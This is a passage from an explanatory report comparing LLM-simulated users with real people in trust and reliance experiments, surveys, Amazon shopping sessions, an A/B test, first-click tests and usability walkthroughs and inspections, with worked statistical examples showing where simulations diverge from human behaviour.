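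The simulated sessions also do not test the main finding, because the researchers used them to study the assistant's replies rather than how well the players did afterwards.

Because the full simulations diverged from the human conversations, Li and colleagues used a more limited method to test what causes the assistant's behaviour. They had a language model change one feature of each of a set of real participants' messages, then sent both versions to the assistant with the same board and conversation history. For example, "Would a7 be a good move now?" became "What would be a good move now?" Over 149 such pairs, the share of replies that gave the best move rose from 46% to 94%. The same edit also increased direct answers from three other assistant models by 18 to 55 percentage points. This method requires existing human conversations and tests only the next reply, but it doesn't depend on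 a language model behaving like a person for a whole session.

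## Trust, reliance and questionnaire answers

Deciding whether to accept a single answer is a much smaller task for a simulated user than holding a whole conversation. For many AI products, it is also the most important decision, because a wrong answer does harm only when somebody acts on it. The models tested so far predict poorly how often people rely on an answer. They do better on questionnaires, where their answers often lead to the same overall conclusion as people's answers. However, the models' answers vary too little and can badly misrepresent the differences between groups.

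### How trust and reliance come apart

People can distrust a system and still use its answers. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said in interviews that AI hallucinates, reasons shallowly and is weak at maths, yet they relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but consulted them less, partly because of social barriers to asking. People also decide case by case whether to rely on a system, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out, so the task matters as well as their general impression of the system. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it.

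People's ratings of an AI agent and their reliance on it can move in opposite directions. In *Rel-A.I.* (2024), participants played a geography quiz with two AI agents, one usually confident and the other usually hesitant. They rated the hesitant agent as less competent (2.45 out of 5, against 3.35), and fewer wanted to work with it again (40%, against 74%). They also relied on it less overall, for about 41% of its answers against 67%. But when both agents used the same moderately confident phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", participants relied on the hesitant agent about 5 percentage points more often. That makes sense if "pretty sure" is the most confident the hesitant agent ever gets, but the ratings alone would not have predicted it.

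In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI advisor. On the first four, the advisor argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. On the fifth, which participants had already answered correctly and confidently, both kinds of advisor argued for the wrong answer. Participants who learned the correct answer after each question gave in to the previously wrong advisor 21% of the time and to the previously right one 67% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, and the difference was not significant. Participants without feedback had resisted false claims more often than true ones on the earlier questions, so they seem to have noticed problems with particular answers without becoming warier of the advisor.

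In another of the team's experiments, however, where everyone received feedback, participants' ratings of the advisors broadly matched how often they had relied on them.

### A user with nothing to lose

Reliance is a decision under risk. An answer is worth checking when

chance that it is wrong × cost of acting on a wrong answer > cost of checking

Suppose an airline's chatbot has a 5% chance of quoting the wrong baggage fee, and the mistake would cost a traveller $60. Not checking costs her 0.05 × $60 = $3 on average, so she should check the price list unless she would pay more than $3 to avoid reading it. A simulated user loses no money if the fee is wrong and spends no effort reading the list, so its choice can come only from the prompt and from what the model has learned about how people behave. Its trust ratings have a similar problem, because it has never relied on an assistant and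 been let down.

Human participants risk little in these experiments too. Scores in Rel-A.I. did not affect anyone's pay, and Jones and colleagues offered no money for correct answers, so people may behave differently when their savings or health are at stake. But participants still bring habits from situations where mistakes had consequences for them, and they get tired of checking.

A prompt can supply the missing attitude, but this makes the measurement circular. In *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 filled in a questionnaire about trust in language models 800 times while playing invented Americans. The persona specified age, gender, education, income and trust in language models, so the answers partly repeat the prompt. The trust ratings in the Rufus study have a milder form of this problem, because the twins' personas drew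 on the participants' own feedback.

A simulated user's stated views also do not reliably predict its behaviour. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the Trust Game, in which one player receives $10 and sends any part of it to a second player. The amount sent is tripled, and the second player decides how much to return. The researchers asked three open models which kinds of people are most trusting, then had each model play 50 different people. The larger of two Llama models ranked age groups by trust in exactly the reverse order of the amounts its characters later sent. Its predictions for openness to experience, a personality trait, matched perfectly. Its ranking of the age groups also matched when the researchers asked it to predict dollar amounts instead of trust. Developers who want to know how simulated users will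 behave in a task should therefore have them perform it instead of asking how trusting they are.

### Rely or look it up

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested this by repeating another part of Rel-A.I. with models in place of people. In the original, 50 people answered questions on college mathematics, abstract algebra, philosophy, world religion and law. After each question, they saw the beginning of an AI agent's reply, with the answer hidden, and chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later. They earned points for relying on a correct answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking it up.

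With the answer hidden, participants had little information besides the subject and the agent's wording. The wording expressed strong certainty ("I'm certain it's..."), moderate certainty ("I think it's...") or weak certainty ("I'm not sure it's..."). Five subjects and three levels of certainty give 15 reliance rates.

Wang and Hu gave the same 90 questions to seven open models. Some models wrote their decision. For the others, the researchers recorded the probabilities the model gave to two options labelled A and B, then swapped the labels and averaged the results. The figures below for Phi-3.5-mini come from written decisions, and those for the other two models come from probabilities.

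| Subject and certainty | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics, strong | 90.1% | 43.2% | 55.2% | 94.8% |
| Law, strong | 83.3% | 33.4% | 1.8% | 85.8% |
| College mathematics, moderate | 58.5% | 35.0% | 48.8% | 94.8% |
| Law, moderate | 49.6% | 23.7% | 0.3% | 87.8% |
| College mathematics, weak | 14.6% | 13.5% | 0.9% | 83.3% |
| Law, weak | 7.3% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 69.3% |

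Phi relied on nearly all of the agent's answers, even those that expressed uncertainty. Qwen 72B almost never relied on the agent for law questions, and Qwen 0.5B, the smallest model, chose to look up every answer.

Mistral Small matched people most closely, with an average error of 22.5 percentage points over the 15 rates. Its error averaged 44 points when the agent expressed strong certainty, 21 when it expressed moderate certainty and under 3 when it expressed weak certainty. People relied on the most confident answers 83% to 90% of the time, while Mistral Small's rate never exceeded 53%. A developer who used this simulated user to judge the risk of people accepting confident mistakes would have estimated that risk at about half its actual size.

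The simulated differences between subject areas were wrong too. People relied on strongly worded answers 5.8 points more often for philosophy than for law, but for Mistral Small the difference was 19.1 points, an error of 13.3. Its average error in these differences, over every pair of subject areas at each level of certainty, was 8.3 points, compared with 4.6 for guessing that the subject area makes no difference.

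Two groups of people wouldn't agree perfectly either. Nobody has run the human experiment twice, so Wang and Hu calculated the expected disagreement from the published rates and arrived at 3.5 points. The reasoning is easy to follow for moderate certainty, where each rate rests on 500 decisions (50 people with ten questions each):

standard error of one rate near 50% = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 2.2 points

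Comparing two subjects in two samples involves four such rates, which doubles the standard error to about 4.5 points. The average size of a random error is about 0.8 times its standard error, or 3.6 points here. This calculation assumes all decisions are independent, but each participant made 90 of them, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

Subject matter had only small effects on how much people relied on AI. Only eight of the 30 effects are clearly different from zero, and all eight compare mathematics or algebra with one of the other three subjects. The human data therefore show little more than that people rely on AI somewhat more for maths. Qwen 7B got the direction right in seven of those eight cases but missed the actual rates by an average of 43.5 points, so a correct direction is very weak evidence that a model's rates are usable.

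Small changes to the prompt also affected the results. Swapping the labels A and B moved Mistral Small's rates by an average of 7.6 points. Giving Phi personas that varied in trivia knowledge and answer-checking habits cut its error in rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points but raised its error in subject effects from 10.3 to 17.2.

This is weak evidence about what the best current models could do, because all seven models date from 2024 and the largest has 72 billion parameters. The human data are also limited. Rel-A.I. published only the 15 averages, without individual choices or a list of which wording went with which question, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct the pairings. The models also received each question in a fresh conversation, whereas people had time to form an impression of each agent. The geography quiz showed that such impressions can change how people read the same phrase.

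Stronger models have faced similar decisions, but not while simulating human users. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven models 324 scenarios that stated every cost and probability and asked them to decide whether to rely on an imperfect partner, check its work or help it. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best possible choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios. Most of the other models checked too much. In 32 scenarios where a test cost more than it was expected to save, Claude Sonnet 5 chose to test 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. In one case, six of the seven models chose a test that cost 0.30 and would reduce the expected loss by only 0.046.

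Neither habit closely resembles the behaviour of people in Jones and colleagues' experiments, who kept following an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row. Near-perfect reliance is desirable in an AI agent, but a simulated user should make the mistakes people make. Chu and Huang had no human participants and did not ask the models to play anyone, so their results do not show whether a frontier model could imitate a person's poor judgement if instructed to.

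### The right conclusion from answers that are too alike

Simulated users can be less accurate on questionnaires and still be useful, because a team often needs only the overall result. In October 2026, Nielsen Norman Group's *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* reported a simple test. The firm, a user experience (UX) research and training company, had earlier asked 604 technology and design professionals to name the field that studies people's needs and turns the findings into product recommendations. It then put the question to 120 simulated respondents on a commercial platform. About 70% of people and 84% of simulated respondents used a UX-related term. Both surveys supported the conclusion that no other name has displaced UX.

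The 120 simulated respondents gave far fewer distinct answers than the 604 human respondents. A smaller sample will usually contain fewer, so the fair comparison is with random groups of 120 people drawn from the 604. Sample size can't explain why only 16% of the simulated answers lacked a UX term, compared with 30% of the human answers. A team using the survey to find alternative names would have had about 181 human answers without a UX term to look through, but only 19 simulated ones. The platform also sometimes reworded the question and ran it as an interview, which may have influenced the answers.

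Simulated users' ratings also varied less between tasks than people's did in *What Would GPT Click* (2026), where both groups rated a series of website tasks on a seven-point scale. The share giving the top score had a standard deviation across tasks of 22.6 percentage points for people and 8.7 for simulated users. For the bottom score, the standard deviations were 8.0 and 0.5 points. A designer can't identify which task is causing trouble from ratings that barely change between tasks.

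Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questionnaire items about work and organisational change. The standard deviation of a single respondent's answers was 0.79 points for the simulated employees and 1.19 for the real ones, so the simulated answers covered a narrower part of the scale. A simple classifier could distinguish simulated answers from human ones almost perfectly.

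The researchers combined several statistical comparisons into a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The best language model scored 0.81, and a Gaussian copula, a standard statistical model fitted to other employees' answers, scored 0.82. The copula needs human answers, so it can't replace a survey nobody has run, but its score shows that the language models added little to what existing data could provide.

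Simulated answers that look plausible one at a time can also lead an analyst to false findings. A formula for predicting one set of answers from others explained 28% of the variation among real employees when fitted to human data. When fitted to simulated data, it predicted real employees' answers less accurately than using the average for everyone. The simulated data also showed four statistically significant indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another through a third, that the human data did not.

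### Distorted differences between groups

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested whether simulated respondents can show product teams which customers feel most strongly about something. It used two large surveys, the General Social Survey in the United States and the World Values Survey, with data from 63 countries. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, received real respondents' demographic details and predicted their answers.

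When the models gave a probability for each possible answer, their overall distributions on the American questions were close to the real ones. Their individual predictions were no more accurate than a lookup table of the most common answer among people with similar demographics. The table was right 58.9% of the time on the American survey, which the best model only matched, and 38.8% of the time on the international survey, where the models were right 17% to 28% of the time.

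The models also treated demographics as far more decisive than they are. Chen and colleagues measured this with η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups:

η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' real confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. Education groups differed by less than 5 percentage points in reality, but by 74 in the simulation, on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers put the strongest view in the wrong group in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. Larger models did no better, and often did worse.

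The typical gap between simulated groups was two to four times as large as the human gap, though some of the excess is probably noise. The human gaps come from the full surveys, while the simulated ones come from about 100 respondents per question, and the difference between the highest and lowest of several small groups tends to be too big by chance. Chance can't plausibly explain a simulated gap of 74 points where the human gap was 5.

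Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found much less distortion. When they changed only the job role in a simulated employee's profile, answers moved by 0.49 standard deviations. Among real people, managers and other staff differed by 0.46. For education, the figures were 0.33 for simulated employees and 0.44 for real people.

Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė looked at how far the average moved, while Chen and colleagues looked at η² and at the share of each group near the top of the scale. Both of the latter depend on the spread of answers within groups. Take two equally large groups on a five-point scale, with invented numbers and, for simplicity, a smooth bell curve of answers:

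| | People | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Average of group A | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Average of group B | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| η² | 4% | 50% |
| Share above 3 in group A | 42% | 16% |
| Share above 3 in group B | 58% | 84% |

The simulated averages are exactly right, but everyone in a group answers almost alike, so the groups hardly overlap and a 16-point gap in the share of answers above 3 becomes a 68-point gap. Too little variation in the answers can therefore be enough to make the public look polarised. The topics also differed, and models may stereotype political views more strongly than attitudes at work.

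A good overall result doesn't rule out errors of this kind. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* found that simulated answers to common political questions came within about 4 points of the human percentages overall, but missed by 10 points on average within subgroups and by up to 30 in the smallest ones. Human percentages for very small subgroups are also imprecise, so not all of the 30-point difference is due to the models.

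### Why more simulated respondents don't help

Simulated respondents are cheap, so it is tempting to make up for their flaws with numbers. That reduces random error but not bias. Suppose people's true average satisfaction with a chatbot is 3.5 out of 5, while simulated users average 4.0, half a point too high. Individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. For *n* respondents:

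95% error bar = ± 1.96 × 1 / √n

typical total error = √(bias² + 1/n)

| Simulated respondents | 95% interval around an average of 4.0 | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.61 to 4.39 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 3.80 to 4.20 | 0.51 |
| 400 | 3.90 to 4.10 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 3.98 to 4.02 | 0.50 |

The interval shrinks towards 4.0, and people's true average of 3.5 is outside it from the start. The error bar measures only how much the result would change if the team ran the same simulation again, not how far the simulated answers are from people's.

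A random sample of people has no such bias, so its typical error is 1/√n. That is 0.5 with four people, the same as with 10,000 simulated respondents, and 0.2 with 25 people. Reduced spread in the simulated ratings makes the error bar more misleading, because a standard deviation of 0.5 would halve it without reducing the half-point bias.

Subtracting half a point works in this example only because the true average is known. In practice, a team needs human answers to estimate the bias. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) is about when such evidence justifies trusting a simulated panel, correcting it or abandoning it.

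## Clicks, usability problems and A/B tests on websites and apps

Human data can reveal such a bias, and much more of this data is available from shopping sites and phone apps than from chatbot experiments. One comparison uses data from two million shoppers. Most of these sites and apps are not AI systems, and they should be easier to simulate because a page mostly stays the same while the user decides what to click. Even so, models predict a shopper's next step poorly and seldom give up or get lost as people do. They are better at listing a design's flaws than at reproducing how people behave when they encounter them.

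### Predicting a shopper's next action

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang et al., 2025) uses 31,865 shopping sessions, containing 230,965 actions, from 3,526 Amazon customers who had opted into a beta test. Each session begins with a search and ends when the customer clicks to buy or closes the browser. At each step, a model receives a text version of the pages so far and the customer's actions on them, and must predict the next action. After a wrong prediction, it continues from the customer's real action, so its errors don't accumulate as they would in a full simulation.

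A prediction counts as correct only if the type of action, its target and any typed text all match exactly. A model that searches for "tee connectors" when the customer typed "tee connector" gets no credit. When Sun and colleagues applied a similarly strict rule to product choices with Rufus, the twins matched their shoppers in one of 80 sessions.

A second dataset is smaller but includes more about each person. For *OPeRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) recorded 51 people shopping on Amazon as usual for four weeks. They collected 692 sessions with 28,904 actions, two-thirds of which were scrolling. After they removed scrolling, page changes and anything involving Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, 5,856 actions remained. Participants also filled in a survey about their personality and shopping habits, and were occasionally asked in a pop-up to explain what they had just done.

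Lu and colleagues tested models on both datasets. They prompted some and fine-tuned others, which means training them further on recorded sessions.

| Model | Correct on the larger dataset | Correct on OPeRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | not tested | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 11.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 9.3% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 17.3% | 35.1% |

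The scoring makes these figures look worse than they are. Shoppers who started again from the same page would often click something else, and neither study has a human baseline to account for this. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that people may not repeat their own typos and half-random clicks.

However, a crude rule beats every prompted model on the larger dataset. Closing the browser accounts for 27,433 of the roughly 199,000 actions that follow an opening search, so always predicting that the customer will leave would be right about 14% of the time, if the test sessions resemble the rest. Similarly, about 14% of sessions end in a purchase, so always predicting a purchase would give an F1 score of about 24%, compared with 20% for the best prompted model and 34% for the best fine-tuned one.

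One reason is that prompted models rarely leave a site without buying. In the OPeRA test, 40 of 90 sessions ended without a purchase. GPT-4.1 predicted 29 exits, but only five came at the right moment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which simulated the shoppers in the Rufus study, predicted none.

The models also stopped searching too early. Amazon customers averaged 2.82 searches per session and used filters less than a seventh as often as they searched, while prompted models tended to keep their first query and filter the results. When one customer typed "tee conector" and then corrected the spelling, the fine-tuned Qwen model predicted the correction, but Claude clicked on a product from the misspelled search.

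Giving models the shopper's persona did not improve their exact predictions. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 was right 21.5% of the time with the persona and 22.1% without it. The persona did make most models slightly better at predicting the kind of click, such as opening a review.

Fine-tuning helped much more, but even the best model was wrong about two times in three. Lu and colleagues kept the test sessions out of the training data, but they don't say whether the same shoppers appear in both sets of sessions. If they do, the model may have learned some of those shoppers' habits, which a team with a new product couldn't rely on.

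Lu and colleagues think current models may already be useful when group behaviour only needs to be plausible. They advise against relying on the models for A/B tests, where small differences in what users do can lead to the wrong decision.

### An A/B test with simulated shoppers

Several of the same researchers had tried an A/B test anyway. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows visitors one of two versions of a page and compares what they do. In *Agent A/B*, Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2025) tested a change to the filter panel beside Amazon's search results. The current panel lists every filter, and the new one hides those with little similarity to the search query.

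Two million real customers took part in one experiment. In parallel, 1,000 simulated shoppers, 500 for each version, did tasks on the live site, such as finding a well-reviewed smart speaker for under $40. The simulated shoppers ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet through UXAgent, the system used for the Rufus twins.

| Average per session | People, current panel | Simulated, current panel | Simulated, shorter panel |
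|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 6.40 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Products clicked | 6.96 | 1.87 | 2.09 |
| Filters clicked | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Purchases | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| All actions | 15.96 | 6.05 | 6.60 |

Lu and colleagues report that both the simulated shoppers and real customers bought more with the shorter panel. But they give human figures only for the current panel, so readers can't check how much real purchases changed or whether the change could be due to chance.

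The simulated effect is doubtful as well. With the current panel, 403 of 500 simulated shoppers bought something, and with the shorter one 414 did. The paper calls this difference significant, with a χ² of 5.51. The counts themselves give a much smaller value:

difference = 82.8% − 80.6% = 2.2 points

standard error = √(0.817 × 0.183 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 2.4 points

χ² ≈ (2.2 / 2.4)² ≈ 0.8

The test statistic must be at least 3.84 to be significant at the usual level. Chance could easily produce a difference of 2.2 points between two identical panels, and even if the simulated shoppers had ignored the panel, the difference would have had an even chance of being in the right direction. To detect a real difference of this size four times out of five, the team would need about 4,800 simulated shoppers per version. At the study's cost of about $2.90 per shopper, this would cost about $28,000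 in total, and the result still might not hold for people.

People searched more than four times as often as the simulated shoppers and clicked nearly four times as many products, but used filters only about half as often. Filter clicks made up 2% of people's actions and almost 10% of the simulated shoppers' actions. This difference may bias the comparison of the two versions, because simulated shoppers who use the filter panel too much could exaggerate the effect of any change to it, good or bad.

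The study's set-up probably explains some of the gap in activity. Each simulated shopper had a purchase to make and at most 20 actions to make it, while real customers came for their own reasons, including browsing.

### Where people click first

Even a single click is hard for an LLM to predict. *What Would GPT Click*, the study whose simulated task ratings barely varied, mainly covers first-click tests, in which participants see a still image of a page and click where they would start a given task. The researchers had GPT-4.1 repeat 12 such studies from real design projects, with 3,431 participants and 45 tasks. They gave the model the image and a list of clickable areas because it couldn't place clicks accurately by itself. In the main version, the model estimated how many people in the whole group would click each area, rather than playing one person at a time.

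In 71% of tasks, the area with the most simulated clicks was also the one people clicked most. The overall distribution of simulated clicks differed significantly from people's in 53% of tasks, but the lack of a significant difference in the rest doesn't prove that the distributions matched. People clicked on an average of nine different areas per task, while simulated users clicked on 5.4.

A simulation can correctly predict where most people click and still miss a usability problem. Suppose 100 people want to cancel a membership, and 55 click "Account", which is right, while 30 click "Offers". A simulation that puts 95 clicks on "Account" identifies the most popular choice but misses that almost a third of users start in the wrong place. GPT-4.1 often made this kind of error. It put most of its clicks on one area whose label was related to the wording of the task, and it mostly missed where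 people misread similar labels or clicked on banners that looked interactive.

Having the model play individual participants, which is how most simulated users work, made the results worse. The distribution of clicks differed from people's in 96% of tasks because nearly all the personas clicked the same area, and the average number of different areas clicked fell to 1.2. In the group version, replacing generic personas with details of the real sample did not significantly change the clicks. GPT-5.2 with reasoning spread its clicks somewhat more widely, over an average of 6.5 areas, but it did not match the areas people clicked most, or their overall distribution of clicks, significantly better.

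All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, the company whose testing platform supplied the studies, so they have a stake in tests with people. The data are also private, so others cannot check the results. The comparison is fair, since the participants did the original tests for ordinary design work. The paper's forecast that later models will have the same faults is less well supported, because it rests on two models from one developer.

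### Models that rarely get lost

In a cognitive walkthrough, someone goes through an interface step by step, explaining each move, to show whether a new user could work out what to do. In *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough*, Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025) compared walkthroughs by people, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a language-learning app and a travel-booking app. They wrote six tasks for each app around places where they expected trouble. Five people did the walkthrough for each app, saying where they would tap while a researcher operated the app. GPT-4 went through each app five times and Gemini three times.

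| | People | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 88.2% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Steps per completed task | 10.4 | 7.6 | 7.5 |

The ten people together identified ten places where a user might go wrong. All 16 model runs together identified three. (The paper also gives an average of 7.5 per person, which is hard to reconcile with a total of ten when each person used only one app. The average may count the same place more than once.)

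People took longer partly because they explored. One participant looking for a German podcast tried "live", then "review", then "explore", and said she wanted to know what was in each anyway. Others misremembered where they had seen a feature and went back to the wrong screen. The models had a complete record of earlier screens and always took the option they rated most likely.

The prompts made the agents better at navigating. With a simpler prompt, GPT-4 strayed from its task, tapping an advertisement for more courses when it had to find a lesson on ordering food. Zhong and colleagues then told it to list the possible actions and rate each one before choosing, and they added a second model to intervene when the first got stuck in a loop. These changes were needed to get usable sessions, but they also removed some of the behaviour that a walkthrough is supposed to reveal.

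Arends, Winkelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Realistic Artificial User-Guided Usability Test Executions Using GenAI*, found the same conflict while building vizron, a system of simulated users for web applications. The agents' focus on reaching the goal interfered with realistic personas, so the researchers propose separating the part that operates the website from the part that represents the user.

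The walkthrough had only ten human participants, eight of them aged 18 to 23. Most used similar apps at least a few times a month. Less experienced users would probably have completed fewer tasks, which would widen the gap.

### Inspecting an interface and imitating its user

Zhong and colleagues then repeated the walkthrough and also asked the models to rate how confusing each screen was. These ratings did predict where people had trouble. In all six runs, the odds that people had trouble were significantly higher on screens the model had flagged, at 2.2 to 7.5 times the odds on other screens. When the models rated single screens without walking through the app, the odds were only 1.3 to 2.2 times as high, and the difference was significant in just two of six runs.

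So a model can identify a confusing screen without having trouble using it. In the first walkthrough, a participant looking for a lesson about food saw two places it might be and didn't know which to try. GPT-4 identified the same two places, picked the more likely one and moved on without mentioning a problem.

Inspecting an interface differs from the interactor and evaluator roles of a simulated user. An inspector looks for anything that might cause trouble, including flaws that most users would never notice, while an imitation of a user has to overlook things, forget things and sometimes fail. An inspector's list also doesn't show how many users each flaw will affect, which a good imitation could estimate.

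Earlier in 2025, the same team tested inspection directly in *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025), using a method in which an expert checks screens against a list of design principles, such as always showing users what the system is doing. GPT-4 and ten experienced freelancers, five per app, examined screenshots of a flat-rental app and a language-learning app. GPT-4 found 73% of the known problems in the rental app and 77% in the language app, while each app's five experts together found 57% and 63%. A single expert found fewer than a fifth on average. The experts also found fewer problems from task to task, while GPT-4's performance held steady.

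### Counting missed problems and false alarms

Those percentages are recall, the share of real problems that an inspector finds. They leave out precision, the share of reported problems that are real:

recall = real problems found / all real problems

precision = real problems found / all problems reported

For the two apps combined, the published counts give this picture:

| | GPT-4 | Five experts per app |
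|---|---|---|
| Real problems found, of 246 | 184 | 147 |
| False alarms | 95 | 9 |
| Recall | 75% | 60% |
| Precision | 66% | 94% |
| Most severe problems found, of 14 | 9 | 10 |
| Problems spanning several screens found, of 13 | 6 | 11 |

GPT-4 found more problems than the experts, but a third of its reports were wrong, and it did no better than they did on the most severe problems. For example, it criticised the phone's own Wi-Fi icon as if it belonged to the app. It also reported the same flaws on later screens, which added 17 duplicates that the table leaves out. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 146 and 141 real problems, about as many as the experts, but raised more false alarms than GPT-4 (137 and 123).

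The prompt probably contributed to both the high recall and the low precision. It required GPT-4 to find at least two problems for each of ten principles in every task, or at least 80 per app. The example of the experts' instructions that Zhong and colleagues print has no such minimum. With a quota, the experts might have found more real problems but also invented some.

Someone has to check every report, and at ten minutes each, 95 false alarms take about 16 hours, compared with an hour and a half for nine. The ten freelancers received $300 in total, so the extra checking could easily cost more than hiring them. A missed problem can cost even more if it stops people from booking or paying. A single percentage doesn't show these differences, so a team comparing inspectors would learn more by counting misses by severity and estimating the time that false alarms will take.

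Other tests of inspection tools have also found a considerable share of false alarms. *Does GenAI Make Usability Testing Obsolete?* (2025) reports precision of 0.61 to 0.66, as judged by two usability experts, for a tool that predicts problems in iPhone apps. In LSU's *Can AI Spot Problems with Apps’ User Interface Design Better than Users?* (2026), 15 professional developers agreed with about 82% of the problems that another tool reported on 15 app screens. Developers may judge differently from usability experts, so the two figures don't show which tool is better.

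A more serious flaw is that recall depends on who wrote the list of real problems. Zhong and colleagues combined everything that GPT-4, the freelancers and five trained research assistants had reported, then removed the false alarms. For example, if a model finds 80 problems and experts find 60, with 40 in common, the combined list has 100 entries, so the model scores 80% and the experts 60%. Against a list from the experts alone, the model would score 67% and the experts 100%. Including the research assistants reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The list also contains what inspectors consider problems, not what users had trouble with, because nobody observed users of either app.

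The walkthrough study compared the models' warnings with real people's difficulties, but it reports odds instead of precision (the share of warnings that were correct). If people had trouble on 10% of the screens that a model left unflagged, odds 5.5 times as high would mean trouble on about 38% of the flagged screens, so most warnings would still be false alarms.

A model can also base its list of problems on a recording of a real user. The research firm MeasuringU had four of its researchers and two models, ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, list the problems in the same six-minute video of a usability test. According to Scott's *AI found one real bug*, the models reported 11 problems that none of the researchers had listed, and only one was real.

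But a handful of participants can't show that a warning is false. A problem that affects one user in ten has only a 41% chance of appearing in a test with five people (1 − 0.9⁵). A warning that no participant confirms may therefore describe a real but rare problem, and a team should count it separately from one that is plainly wrong, like the complaint about the Wi-Fi icon.

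## Why session counts match people better than choices and ratings

In the Rufus study, Sun and colleagues found that simulated users matched people on structural measures, such as task completion and number of turns, but not on product choices, strategies or feelings. This pattern looks like a general rule, and turn counts were also close to people's in customer service, tutoring and trip planning. At least seven causes could produce it, but researchers have tested few of them experimentally. The rule also has large exceptions, some in the Rufus data.

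### The instruction fixes the goal

People and simulated users in a usability test usually get the same written task, which determines much of what they do. The Rufus shoppers were given a product type and a budget, and told to finish by adding a product to the cart. Almost anyone who follows those instructions will ask Rufus a question or two, pick something and stop. In τ-bench, the agent's policy also requires customers to identify themselves and confirm changes, whatever their temperament. Session lengths can therefore match even if the simulated user doesn't resemble any particular person.

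None of these studies randomly assigned tighter and looser instructions to see whether agreement changed. Comparisons between studies give mixed hints. Real Amazon customers, who came for their own reasons, took more than twice as many actions as simulated shoppers with a purchase to make. But in the trip-planning study, where users had only a loose goal, people and simulated users took a similar number of turns.

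### Helpful habits and typical answers

Developers train chat models to be polite and cooperative assistants, and the models seem to stay that way when they play customers. This would explain why GPT-4o was two to three times as polite as people in the τ-bench studies.

Zhou and colleagues tried to change this with a prompt that told GPT-5-mini, on 50 tasks, to reveal information gradually, push back, and show frustration after errors. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%, but emotional turns also fell, from 1.3% to 0.7%, although the prompt asked for more frustration. The calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points, so making the simulated customer less polite did not bring the agent's successes and failures on those tasks closer to its results with people. The prompt changed several behaviours at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of cooperation. A cleaner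 test would give the same prompt to one model before and after its assistant training.

Models also favour typical answers. *What Would GPT Click* measures this with normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone clicks the same area of a page and 1 when clicks are spread evenly over all *k* areas:

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ) / ln k

Here each *p* is one area's share of the clicks. If people split their clicks 55, 30, 10 and 5 percent over four areas, the entropy is 0.77. If simulated users split theirs 95, 3, 1 and 1 percent, it is 0.18. In the real tests, entropy averaged 0.61 for people and 0.43 for GPT-4.1.

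Cutting the temperature from 1 to 0.2 had no significant effect on the clicks, nor did restricting the model to its most probable words in a separate run. The narrow spread therefore probably comes from the model's estimate of what people would do rather than from how it picks words, although temperatures above 1 were not tested. GPT-5.2 with reasoning reached an entropy of 0.54, still below people's.

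### What a simulated user lacks

A simulated user loses no time or money and can't be embarrassed. If this were the main cause of the differences, simulated users should do more of everything. They do write longer messages in tutoring, and they asked more questions in one of the τ-bench studies, which makes sense if asking can't embarrass them. But they searched and clicked far less than people on Amazon, where they also had nothing to lose by browsing more. Having nothing to lose therefore explains their long messages better than their short browsing sessions. Researchers can only describe a loss to a model in a prompt, but they could vary what people actually stand to lose, for instance by letting some participants keep what they don't spend. If the gap between people and simulated users grew with the stakes, that would be evidence for this cause.

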